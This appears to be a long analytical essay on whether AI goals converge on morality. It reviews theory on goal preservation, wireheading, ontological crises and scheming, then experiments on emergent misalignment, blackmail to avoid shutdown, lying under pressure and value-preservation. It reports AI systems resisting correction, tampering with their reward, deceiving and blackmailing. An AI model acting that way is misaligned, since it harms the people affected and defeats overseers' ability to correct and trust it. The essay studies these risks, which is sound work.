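*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when an agent would keep its goal. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the one it already has. Whether it keeps its current function depends on how it values the future.

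For an agent that keeps its goal, the value of an action *a* is:

**Q(a) = E[u + γV]**

Here *u* is the score the agent's present utility function gives the immediate result, E marks an expected value, and *V* is the value of the rest of the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. The agent calculates *V* with its *present* utility function, but it assumes the *modified* agent will make the remaining choices. Everitt and his co-authors call an agent that does this realistic.

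They compare it with two other agents. A hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but doesn't account for how changing that function would change its behaviour.

Suppose a stamp collector's score runs from 0 to 1, and a billion stamps score 1. The infection has a 1% chance of producing a billion stamps, so its expected score is 0.01. The device could also replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome a score of 1. It would then have no reason to do anything, so suppose that it collects no stamps. Leaving out γ for simplicity, the three agents would value their options like this:

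| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.01 | 1 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.01 | 0.01 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 0.01 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent gives up stamps for whichever goal is easiest to satisfy, and that goal has nothing to do with morality. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, its only remaining aim is to survive and keep its perfect score, and people may find it hard to stop. The ignorant agent might rewrite itself by accident, because it does not distinguish a harmless change from a disastrous one.

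They proved that if the realistic agent begins by choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. It may still rewrite its code, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that don't make its choices worse by that function. The proof covers only the events that actually happen, so a later version might be badly prepared for situations it will never meet. Hay's device is realistic if its model of the universe includes the device itself, as a perfect model would.

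This is compatible with the story about the paperclip maximiser and its programmers, because the proof assumes that what an agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself. The foundation inspects the device's goal and rewards it for changing, so the proof doesn't apply there. An optimiser may change its goal if somebody responds to the goal itself, but otherwise keeps it.

Goal preservation can cause problems for the people who build the agent. Everitt and his co-authors point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they want to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned, it may also rewrite itself so that it stops learning. These results are about an ideal agent, and it takes experiments to find out whether the machines people train behave the same way.

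### Stamps or a high counter?

A machine could keep its utility function and still surprise its owner if the function refers to something other than stamps. The stamp-collecting robot in Soares's story always takes whichever trinket will lead to the most stamps in its inventory. Some naive philosophers discover that it runs on a computer and has only a few sensors. They reason that it can't be after real stamps, because it has access only to what is inside its head, so it must be trying to get a high number on its internal stamp counter.

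Somebody then tests this by offering the robot either one stamp or an increase of ten on its stamp counter. The robot takes the stamp. It still takes the stamp when the increase is too large to write out. The philosophers conclude that refusing to tamper with the counter must have a value of its own, which they call "stampyness", and that the robot is maximising stampyness.

Soares explains the robot's choices without any such quantity. Like Hay's device, the robot takes the action it predicts will lead to the most stamps, in this case stamps in its inventory. Adding ten to the counter puts no stamps in the inventory, so that option scores 0 and getting the stamp scores 1.

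Someone could build a robot that predicted the reading on its counter instead. The same two options would then score 10 and 1, so it would choose to tamper. The test distinguishes these two robots, whereas the philosophers' theory fits anything a robot might do. The philosophers are also wrong to think that the robot can reach its counter more directly than its inventory, since both are physical things that it affects through its actions.

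The same philosophers see a woman jump in front of a car to save her child, and decide that she must have done it for the pleasure of choosing to. Soares wanted to show that if a robot can aim at stamps, a mother can aim at her child's survival. However, he made up the result of the test, so his story shows only that a machine can aim at something outside itself, and engineers still have to build one that does.

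Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give some reasons to think this will be hard. They imagine a "delusion box" that stands between an agent and the world, and changes what the agent observes in any way the agent chooses. They then ask which of four ideal learning agents would use it:

- An agent that maximises a reward signal sets the signal to its highest value.
- An agent with a goal to reach makes the box produce the observations that count as success.
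- An agent that tries to predict its observations makes them perfectly predictable.
- An agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because fake observations teach it nothing about the world.

The reward maximiser doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to start using it. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, out of a maximum of 1, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure. Ring and Orseau also considered what would happen if the environment could rewrite the agents' programs. In a simple case, the reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own program intact.

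These agents are consistent with Soares's account of his robot. Ring and Orseau define the second agent's goal entirely in terms of what it observes. AIXI, similarly, would be satisfied by a photograph of stamps. A machine whose goal was to *see* a billion stamps would use the delusion box, but Soares's robot would predict that the box adds no stamps to its inventory. Everitt's proof covers agents that might change their utility function, not agents that might change what they observe, so it doesn't settle which kind of machine people will build.

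Miller and his co-authors say that if a machine tampers with its own counter, we were mistaken about its goal, which was a high counter reading all along. This is a reasonable use of the word "goal", but it is little help to an owner who needs to know the machine's goal before switching it on.

Bill Hibbard's remedy is to define the utility function on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. As *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out, this works only if the model is accurate. But an agent with an inaccurate model also has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself.

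### If the world model has no stamps in it

A utility function that depends on a world model may stop making sense when the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model contains. In one example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, and its new model may not contain atoms.

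A stamp collector could have the same problem. Its first model might list stamps as objects and include a total for its utility function to use. Suppose it replaces this with a more accurate model that describes only particles and how they interact. Some of those particles still make up stamps, but nothing in the new model is labelled "stamp", so the machine can't score any outcome until it has decided which arrangements of particles count as stamps.

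de Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate goals. He imagined an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. His method searches for the translation between the two models that lets each one best imitate the other's predictions, both about where the agent will be after each move and about what it will see.

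In the best translation his program found, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one. The new middle position matched each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The method works well in the corridor because the two models are so alike. De Blanc calls it makeshift and says it would take too much computation for large models. He mainly hoped to get other people to work on the problem.

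A translation that gives probabilities could also have strange results for a stamp collector. Suppose a sheet of paper can make either 100 ordinary stamps or a billion microscopic ones, each about as wide as a red blood cell. Under the translation, ordinary stamps certainly count and microscopic ones probably don't. If the machine gives the microscopic ones even a one-in-a-million chance of counting, they are worth an expected 1,000 stamps, ten times as many as the ordinary ones. The machine would therefore cover the world in specks that its owner couldn't recognise as stamps.

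Defining the goal in terms of observations would avoid the crisis, because the agent's possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc notes that AIXI's goal is defined this way, but he rejects the approach for the machines people want to build, since an agent may then tamper with whatever produces its observations. Designers therefore have to choose between a goal that the machine can satisfy by such tampering and one that may need translating when the machine's model changes.

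Some goals can't be translated because they refer to something that doesn't exist, such as phlogiston. Miller and his co-authors suggest that a machine that wanted souls to go to heaven might abandon that goal if it learned that there is no heaven. Knowledge would then have removed a final goal, but the machine couldn't infer from the discovery what to want next.

### Petersen's route to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that a machine trying to work out what its goal means would probably become ethical. He begins by noting that the instruction to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so a machine with any but the simplest goal will have to learn what its final goal is.

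It seems impossible for the machine to correct its own final goal, for a reason Petersen traces to Hume. If it corrects the goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

Petersen's answer is *specificationism*, the view that people can reason about their ends by filling in the details of vague ones. Someone who wants to be happy has to work out what a happy life would be, which is partly a choice of means and partly a discovery of what she wants. She judges the options by coherence, meaning how well her possible goals, her plans and her beliefs fit together. He thinks coherence is definite enough to guide her but too formal to be a goal itself.

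Petersen then argues that coherence has to extend over time. Bostrom thought Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could still be an excellent planner. Petersen replies that a man who has to plot against his Tuesday self seems to change his final goal twice a week, and so violates goal-content integrity, which Bostrom expects of a good planner.

A machine can copy itself or divide into several programs, so there may be no clear difference between its future self and its descendants. Their shared goal connects them. Petersen then extends this reasoning to the machine's designers, who aimed it at their goal just as it aims its successors at its own. If it wants to know what its goal is, it should therefore ask what they wanted. It will realise that people want paperclips for holding paper together and wouldn't want to be turned into paperclips themselves.

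The designer might have been a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first boss at an office supply store. But other people shaped her goals, and Petersen thinks the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. It would have to make the best overall sense of all these goals, and he says doing so is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

He admits that the argument would not apply to a machine with a simple enough goal. If somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble." The argument does not apply to Hay's device for the same reason.

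Even if a machine has to learn its goal, it is doubtful that goal-content integrity would require it to respect the goals of whoever made it, because goal-content integrity is about what will happen in the future. The stamp collector wants its successors to pursue stamps because they can produce more of them, but it has no such reason to serve its predecessors. Similarly, evolution shaped people to have children, but people who understand this still use contraception.

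The designers' wishes could still be good evidence about what "stamp" means, but a machine can use them as evidence without adopting them. Once it has learned that the designers meant gummed paper with a printed value, it no longer needs to consider their other wishes, including their wish to stay alive. Petersen's argument requires the machine to treat those wishes as part of its own goal.

He also infers from the absence of sharp lines that there are no important differences. There is no exact moment when day becomes night, but people can still tell noon from midnight. Similarly, a machine might be unable to say exactly where its own goal ends and its designer's begins, and still see that a stranger's wish to recover from surgery has very little to do with stamps.

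Coherence won't necessarily make the optimiser treat everyone's goals fairly, either. Petersen accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be fully coherent. He thinks a superintelligence would avoid this because it would believe that there are no clear boundaries between agents. But a machine that took everybody's goals into account would still have to decide how much weight to give each, and it could give nearly all the weight to stamp collectors and still be coherent.

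Petersen says that each step of his argument is plausible, but that all of them together are much less so. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and agrees with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

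## Do learning and selection push goals towards morality?

In Hay's thought experiment, the stamp collector's owner writes its goal into its program before switching it on. People instead get their goals from evolution, upbringing and experience, and language models get theirs from training. If the process that makes a mind intelligent also shapes what it wants, intelligent minds may rarely have certain goals, even if minds with those goals are possible. Several writers argue this, but few of them think the process leads to morality.

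### Goals that drift as minds improve

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) argues that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor "diagonal", which would mean that all minds approach the same goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks goals are oblique, which means that they tend to change as a mind improves, but different minds needn't end up with the same goals. Taylor used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the early work on orthogonality took place. She mainly argues against Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, according to which strange goals bring no extra difficulty.

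One of her arguments is that intelligence tends to make an agent's preferences more consistent. A simple agent can't calculate expected utilities in a complicated world, so its preferences will often conflict. A very intelligent agent will tend to remove these conflicts, because other agents could exploit them. Intelligence therefore does affect what an agent wants, but the stamp collector's preferences are already consistent.

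Taylor also argues that you can't tell from an agent's behaviour where its beliefs stop and its values start. Suppose the infection works only if the world's computers are badly defended, and the stamp collector thinks there's a 1% chance that they are. A second device gives that possibility twice the weight, which raises the probability to 1.98%, but it values each stamp half as much if the computers are badly defended. The two differences cancel out, so both devices make the same choices.

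| Plan | Stamp collector's total | Second device's total |
|---|---|---|
| Write to collectors | 170,000 | 168,317 |
| Infect the world's computers | 10,000,000 | 9,900,990 |

Every total for the second device is the stamp collector's total divided by 1.01, so the two devices always make the same choice. Taylor points out that we could describe all agents as having the same utility function and differing only in their beliefs about how much "utility" each outcome contains. Few people think that beliefs are independent of intelligence, so she doubts that values are independent of it either.

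The mathematics is correct, but it weakens the stamp collector argument less than it seems to. If both devices found out how well defended the computers were, their probabilities would no longer differ, and they would still rank the plans the same way. A critic could then say that the collector has a false belief about which outcomes contain utility. But if "utility" is only a label for whatever an agent pursues, there is nothing for this belief to be wrong about, and if it means what is truly worth pursuing, the critic has assumed moral realism.

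Taylor's best model of a limited reasoner is logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It runs a betting market among computer programs and settles the bets when a theorem prover reaches an answer. Some statements can never be proved or disproved. The market still adjusts their probabilities to make them consistent with one another, but the final values can differ from one version of the procedure to another. Taylor suggests adding a symbol for utility to the statements on which the programs bet. A machine's estimates of how good outcomes are would then change as it reasoned, but different machines' estimates would not necessarily converge.

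This is a good description of a machine that has to work out what it values. Hay's device doesn't have to, because its program specifies how to count. Taylor could reply that nobody knows how to build an intelligent machine that keeps such a rule separate from what it learns. She says that designers who tried simple ways of separating beliefs from values found that a powerful enough search may produce a process with its own aims, which then takes over the system. One of her readers was confident that designers could build an "immune system" against such takeovers, but neither the reader nor Taylor had a working example.

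Taylor's other arguments concern what happens when a mind understands the world better. One is that such a mind may face an ontological crisis, because a goal about stamps suits a mind of roughly human intelligence better than one that thinks in terms of quantum fields. She has studied ways of translating old goals into new concepts, such as de Blanc's, and isn't convinced that a satisfactory one exists. But "hospital patient" is just as hard to express in terms of quantum fields, so such drift threatens kind goals as much as silly ones. In a reply to a reader, Taylor said she thought it was impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people already have.

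Taylor's discussion of symmetry comes closest to morality. She thinks people who reflect more on what they value notice more symmetries and adjust their values to respect them. One such symmetry is that a stranger's pain is as bad as one's own, an idea that has persuaded many people to give money to distant strangers. The stamp collector could also respect symmetry, by giving a stamp in Peru the same weight as one in its owner's album. But it would have no reason to extend this to patients, because it doesn't value them.

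Taylor says her view doesn't imply that superintelligences will be morally good. She very roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only three degrees apart, which is almost full convergence, though she adds that it is unclear what question she is answering. One reader guessed 60 degrees. Another objected that if superintelligences can have different values, and only some are acceptable to people, then it matters as much as ever which superintelligences people build. Taylor answered that people would have less influence than this suggests, and that human values would have to change in translation.

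### Intelligence as the only stable aim

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks that goals do converge on one thing, intelligence. Omohundro, who imagined the power-seeking chess computer, listed several instrumental goals that help with almost any final goal, including self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's bolder claim that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes." According to Land, nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one. He regards intelligence as the greatest of these drives because it improves every other means and can improve itself. He expects any mind that serves some outside goal to lose to one that simply makes itself more intelligent.

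Land may be right that final goals start out as means to something else. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors get enough energy, and people now enjoy sweets for their own sake. But the same history has given people many other final goals, including friendship, music and their children's happiness, and people often give up chances to become cleverer in order to pursue them. If means can turn into ends, we should expect a variety of ends, some moral and some not.

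Land also changes the story of Gandhi and the pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi much more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could foresee only after taking it. Land thinks that refusing it means trusting something other than intelligence to decide what to do, and that nobody can argue for refusing without relying on thought. But Gandhi can use the intelligence he already has to judge the risk, just as a patient can think carefully and decline an operation that might affect her mind.

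A stamp collector would treat the pill as a gamble. Suppose that after taking it, the stamp collector would collect ten times as many stamps if it kept its goal and none if it lost that goal. It would take the pill if its chance of keeping the goal was above 10%. A stamp collector could therefore lose its goal while trying to become more intelligent, but nothing in the story makes the new goal moral, or even the same as Land's.

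Taylor reviews a collection of Land's blog posts in *Book Review Xenosystems*. She says his argument succeeds against people who want intelligence simply to serve the values they already have. In her view, those values apply to the real universe only after thinking has developed and changed them. She says more technical versions of orthogonality are mostly about machines, and she doesn't think his argument defeats them so easily.

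Land doesn't expect the outcome to be good for people, but he welcomes it anyway. In his view, goals converge, but not on moral ones. If he is right, hospital patients are no safer than they would be if the orthogonality thesis were true.

### Competition between minds

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a blog post that draws on both Land and Taylor, makes the idea a claim about competition. Its writer accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, that a machine can understand people without caring about them, and that no argument persuades every mind. But he expects the minds that win a long competition to care about intelligence and about keeping their options open. He says the result would be "neither human morality nor paperclips, but intelligence optimization itself."

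He argues that a trivial goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser has to preserve its idea of a paperclip through every change in its understanding of physics, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Meanwhile, it has to defend itself against rivals that don't have these constraints.

A small handicap becomes decisive if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose a stamp collector and a rival start with equal resources and can each double what they invest every month. The collector spends 1% of its resources on stamps each month and invests the rest, while the rival invests everything. After 100 months the rival has 2.7 times as much as the collector, and after 1,000 months it has about 23,000 times as much.

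However, a stamp collector that can plan needn't print any stamps until the competition is over. It could reinvest everything for 1,000 months, as its rival does, and start printing afterwards. The writer replies that it would still have to preserve its idea of a stamp in the meantime. If that uses up a millionth of its resources each month, the rival will be only about 0.1% ahead after 1,000 months. His argument therefore depends on the share of resources this takes, and he has no measurement of it.

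The argument also depends on the machine having competitors. A machine with a trivial goal might gain control before any rival was strong enough to stop it, as Hay's device does. The writer calls this possibility the real crux, and replies that a machine that controlled everything would still have to repair itself, supervise its copies and anticipate new threats, so it could never stop thinking. But these tasks only give the machine a reason to stay intelligent, since a stamp collector could do them all to protect its stamps.

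He finds it hard to believe that such a capable machine would never notice that its goal was an accident of training. It probably would. People also know that evolution gave them their love for their children, but very few conclude they should stop loving them.

His best evidence is how human goals have changed. An urge to explore the next valley has become a wish to map the oldest light in the universe, and a desire for status has led some people to devote their lives to chess. He concludes that goals become more general and abstract as minds become more capable. Sympathy may have changed in the same way, since many people now feel it for strangers and animals as well as their families. But he admits that people have kept their appetites for food and sex. A goal can also become more abstract without becoming kinder.

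One of his readers doubted that competition would favour intelligence, pointing out that ants are extremely successful because they fit their surroundings. The reader argued that small programs that could replicate very easily and copy useful tricks from one another might defeat a few brilliant minds by being fast, numerous and varied. The writer replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is reasonable for ants, but programs could adapt much faster. If the reader is right, competition selects for survival and copying, which intelligence only sometimes helps.

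### When cooperation pays

Competition can also reward agents that treat one another well. In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. A reader of the LessWrong post *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* suggested that cooperation would be a "convergent value" for agents whose whole environment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

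Suppose two stamp collectors meet again and again to trade. In each round they get 3 stamps each if they both deal honestly and 1 each if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the honest trader gets nothing. Each collector deals honestly until the other cheats, and then cheats in every later round. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, an honest collector can expect 3/(1 − δ) stamps in total. One that cheats straight away can expect 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well whenever:

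**3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, δ ≥ 1/2**

Two machines that care only about stamps therefore have a reason to trade honestly if they are more likely than not to meet again. But if each expects the other to cheat, both will keep cheating, so repeated meetings don't guarantee cooperation. And if they know which meeting is the last, each has a reason to cheat in it.

Their honesty is only a means to more stamps. But selection might turn it into a final goal if honest dealing were so reliably useful that agents who liked it for its own sake did better than agents who calculated each time whether to be honest. Something like this may be partly why people value fairness for its own sake. This is the strongest argument from selection for expecting goals that people would recognise as moral.

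Selection for cooperation rewards good behaviour only towards those who can return favours or punish cheats. The patients in the hospitals have nothing to offer a machine that can run every printer in the world, and they can't retaliate. Human morality gives special protection to people in their position, so selection would have to produce a much broader concern than the one it rewards.

### Values that come with the data

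The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that living things and language models get their values from different sources. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so natural selection has given it many separate mechanisms that steer it towards survival, growth and reproduction. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen says that these mechanisms never add up to one utility function, and that natural selection promotes selfishness, since an organism's most basic concern is for itself and its offspring.

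Language models don't have to keep themselves alive, and people select them for being useful, so Heylighen concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. They learn to continue human writing, and most published writing approves of helping people and condemns murder. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong". He thinks that a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as the raw material, because nothing it has read makes that a plausible next step.

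On this account, a language model picks up conventional human morality along with its knowledge. This is the most hopeful of the four views, but Heylighen also expects training to make models seek their users' approval. He warns that chatbots have encouraged paranoid and suicidal thinking by agreeing with users. A machine that seeks approval will often act like one that aims to do right, even though their goals differ.

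Heylighen also has a more general argument against separating intelligence from values. He estimates that even chess has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, so no real machine can search every possibility as Hay's device does. An intelligent agent must ignore nearly all the possibilities, and Heylighen thinks it uses its values to decide what to ignore. In his view, a machine that cared only about paperclips would lack this guidance and could not choose its next step.

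But AlphaZero can't examine every game of chess either. It learned which positions tend to lead to a win, and uses this to decide which moves to examine, without learning anything about kindness. A stamp collector could similarly learn which situations tend to lead to more stamps. Because the search is so large, a machine needs a good sense of what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on its goal.

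Heylighen similarly argues that a paperclip maximiser could never list everything that might get in its way, from hurricanes and rust to termites and nesting birds, let alone plan for it all. This is a reason to doubt that the machine could achieve perfect safety. But people build factories without listing every obstacle, and a dangerous machine would only have to plan better than the people who tried to stop it.

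His claim that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models is best read as a claim about what training usually produces. Bostrom's thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it could be true even if every language model ever built had decent values.

### Counting possible goals

If training shapes goals, it is a mistake to treat a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this criticism in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They were responding to the argument that training is likely to produce schemers, systems that behave well during training only to gain power later, because many possible goals would give a machine a reason to scheme and few would not. People could argue in the same way that few possible goals are moral, so a trained machine probably won't have a moral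 one.

Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that machine learning doesn't work. Suppose a network has learned to label 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs, and then has to label 20 new ones. There are 1,048,576 ways to label the new ones, and only one is correct. If training picked at random from all the ways of labelling that fit the original photographs, the chance of a perfect score would be about one in a million. Real networks often do very well on new photographs, because training strongly favours some ways of fitting the data over others.

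They also objected to the idea that a network has a separate place for its goal, which training could fill with any goal at all. In their view, a "goal" is a convenient summary of how a system behaves, so we should ask what behaviour training produces. Taylor similarly doubts that values can be separated from beliefs, though she reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about human values.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs, or the settings of a network's weights, that produce each pattern of behaviour, rather than the patterns themselves. Suppose programs are 1,000 bits long, and one pattern of behaviour fixes 100 of those bits while another fixes 110. The first, simpler pattern then has 2^10, or 1,024, times as many programs. If we count this way, we should expect networks to tend to learn simple rules, and so to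 often label new photographs correctly. The argument about schemers then depends on whether scheming is a simple way to do well in training.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report *Scheming AIs* was their main target, had relied on a weaker version of the argument, which didn't assume that all goals were equally likely. He thought that because so many different goals could lead to scheming, people should take the possibility seriously until they better understood what training selects for.

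Belrose and Pope are right about raw counts, but Carlsmith's version withstands their objection because its conclusion is much weaker. Hubinger's version considers the simplicity of goals instead of their number, which doesn't clearly favour either side. A rule for counting stamps is much shorter than a full description of human morality would be. But a network that already predicts what people will say about right and wrong may need only a short addition to act on those predictions. Experiments are needed to find out whether training makes that addition.

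### Training on bad code

Experiments on language models can show which abilities and kinds of conduct go together under present training methods. They can't rule out other combinations, because an untried method might produce them. They also can't show what a perfectly informed agent would want, since even the best models are far from perfectly informed.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a chosen set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same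 questions.

The researchers also trained a model on similar insecure code, but with the user explaining that it was for a computer security class. That model didn't become hostile, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. The apparent intention to deceive the user seems to matter too. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, some models gave bad answers up to 50% of the time.

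Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got a similar result without training on code in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is very small by current standards. OpenAI researchers found in the same year that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the change.

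These results support Taylor and Heylighen on one point. Training a network on a narrow coding task can change how it behaves towards people in general, so different kinds of bad behaviour seem to be connected, and perhaps different kinds of good behaviour are too. A designer might find it hard to train a model that wrote treacherous code but was otherwise kind.

But the results are evidence against the idea that knowledge will keep a model moral. GPT-4o had been trained on a great deal of text about right and wrong, and none of the 6,000 examples argued that people deserve harm, yet fine-tuning on them still changed its conduct. The experiments don't show that the hostile models had hostile final goals, since most of their answers were still acceptable and the researchers mainly measured what the models wrote.

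### Knowing better and doing worse

Heylighen cites research suggesting that language models' moral reasoning improves as their general reasoning improves. This is evidence about their moral knowledge, which a few studies have compared with their behaviour.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In their written reasoning, models often acknowledged that blackmail was unethical before going ahead with it. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

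Heylighen uses blackmail as an example of an obvious wrong that training can prevent. That may be true, and these rates describe models from the first half of 2025. The scenario was also artificial, since the researchers designed it to leave the model few other ways of protecting itself. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. Still, the models' reasoning resembles the amoralist's. A model that writes that blackmail is wrong may only be reporting what people call wrong, so the experiment can't settle whether the models made sincere moral judgements. It does show that being able to recognise a wrong act doesn't reliably prevent a model from doing it.

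*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Richard Ren and colleagues, measures models' knowledge and honesty separately in more than 1,000 cases. The researchers first ask a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for instance by giving it the job of defending a company's reputation. A model has lied if it changes its answer under pressure, but not if it gives the same wrong answer both times. Larger models had more accurate beliefs, but they weren't more honest.

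This directly tests whether better knowledge brings better conduct, at least for one virtue. Its main weakness is that the pressure to lie usually comes from the model's instructions. A model that lies for a company may be following orders, which larger models do better. Heylighen's prediction that training produces a wish to please fits this result better than his prediction that it produces good morals.

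### Do larger models agree about what is good?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer. They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Because a model may answer differently when someone asks again, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then:

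**P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))**

Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. The probability is 50% if the averages are equal, and about 84% if *x*'s average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5.

The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, and for the largest the chance of a cycle was below 1%. This is what Taylor's argument about consistency predicts. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which looks like the convergence that opponents of the orthogonality thesis expect.

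The models' shared preferences weren't always moral, though. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a preference can be perfectly consistent, just as the stamp collector could consistently value each death at 50,000 stamps.

The questions forced the models to choose, so a model had no simple way to rate two lives as equally valuable, and small biases could look like firm preferences. Choosing between two sentences also isn't the same as acting. The models may agree because companies train them on much of the same text, which could lead to similar answers whether or not the text is right. To test this, researchers would have to compare capable models trained on very different material.

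In other experiments, some models that expected further training to change their values acted to preserve them. If this tendency grows with capability, the values a model happens to acquire early in training could matter more than anything it learns about morality later.
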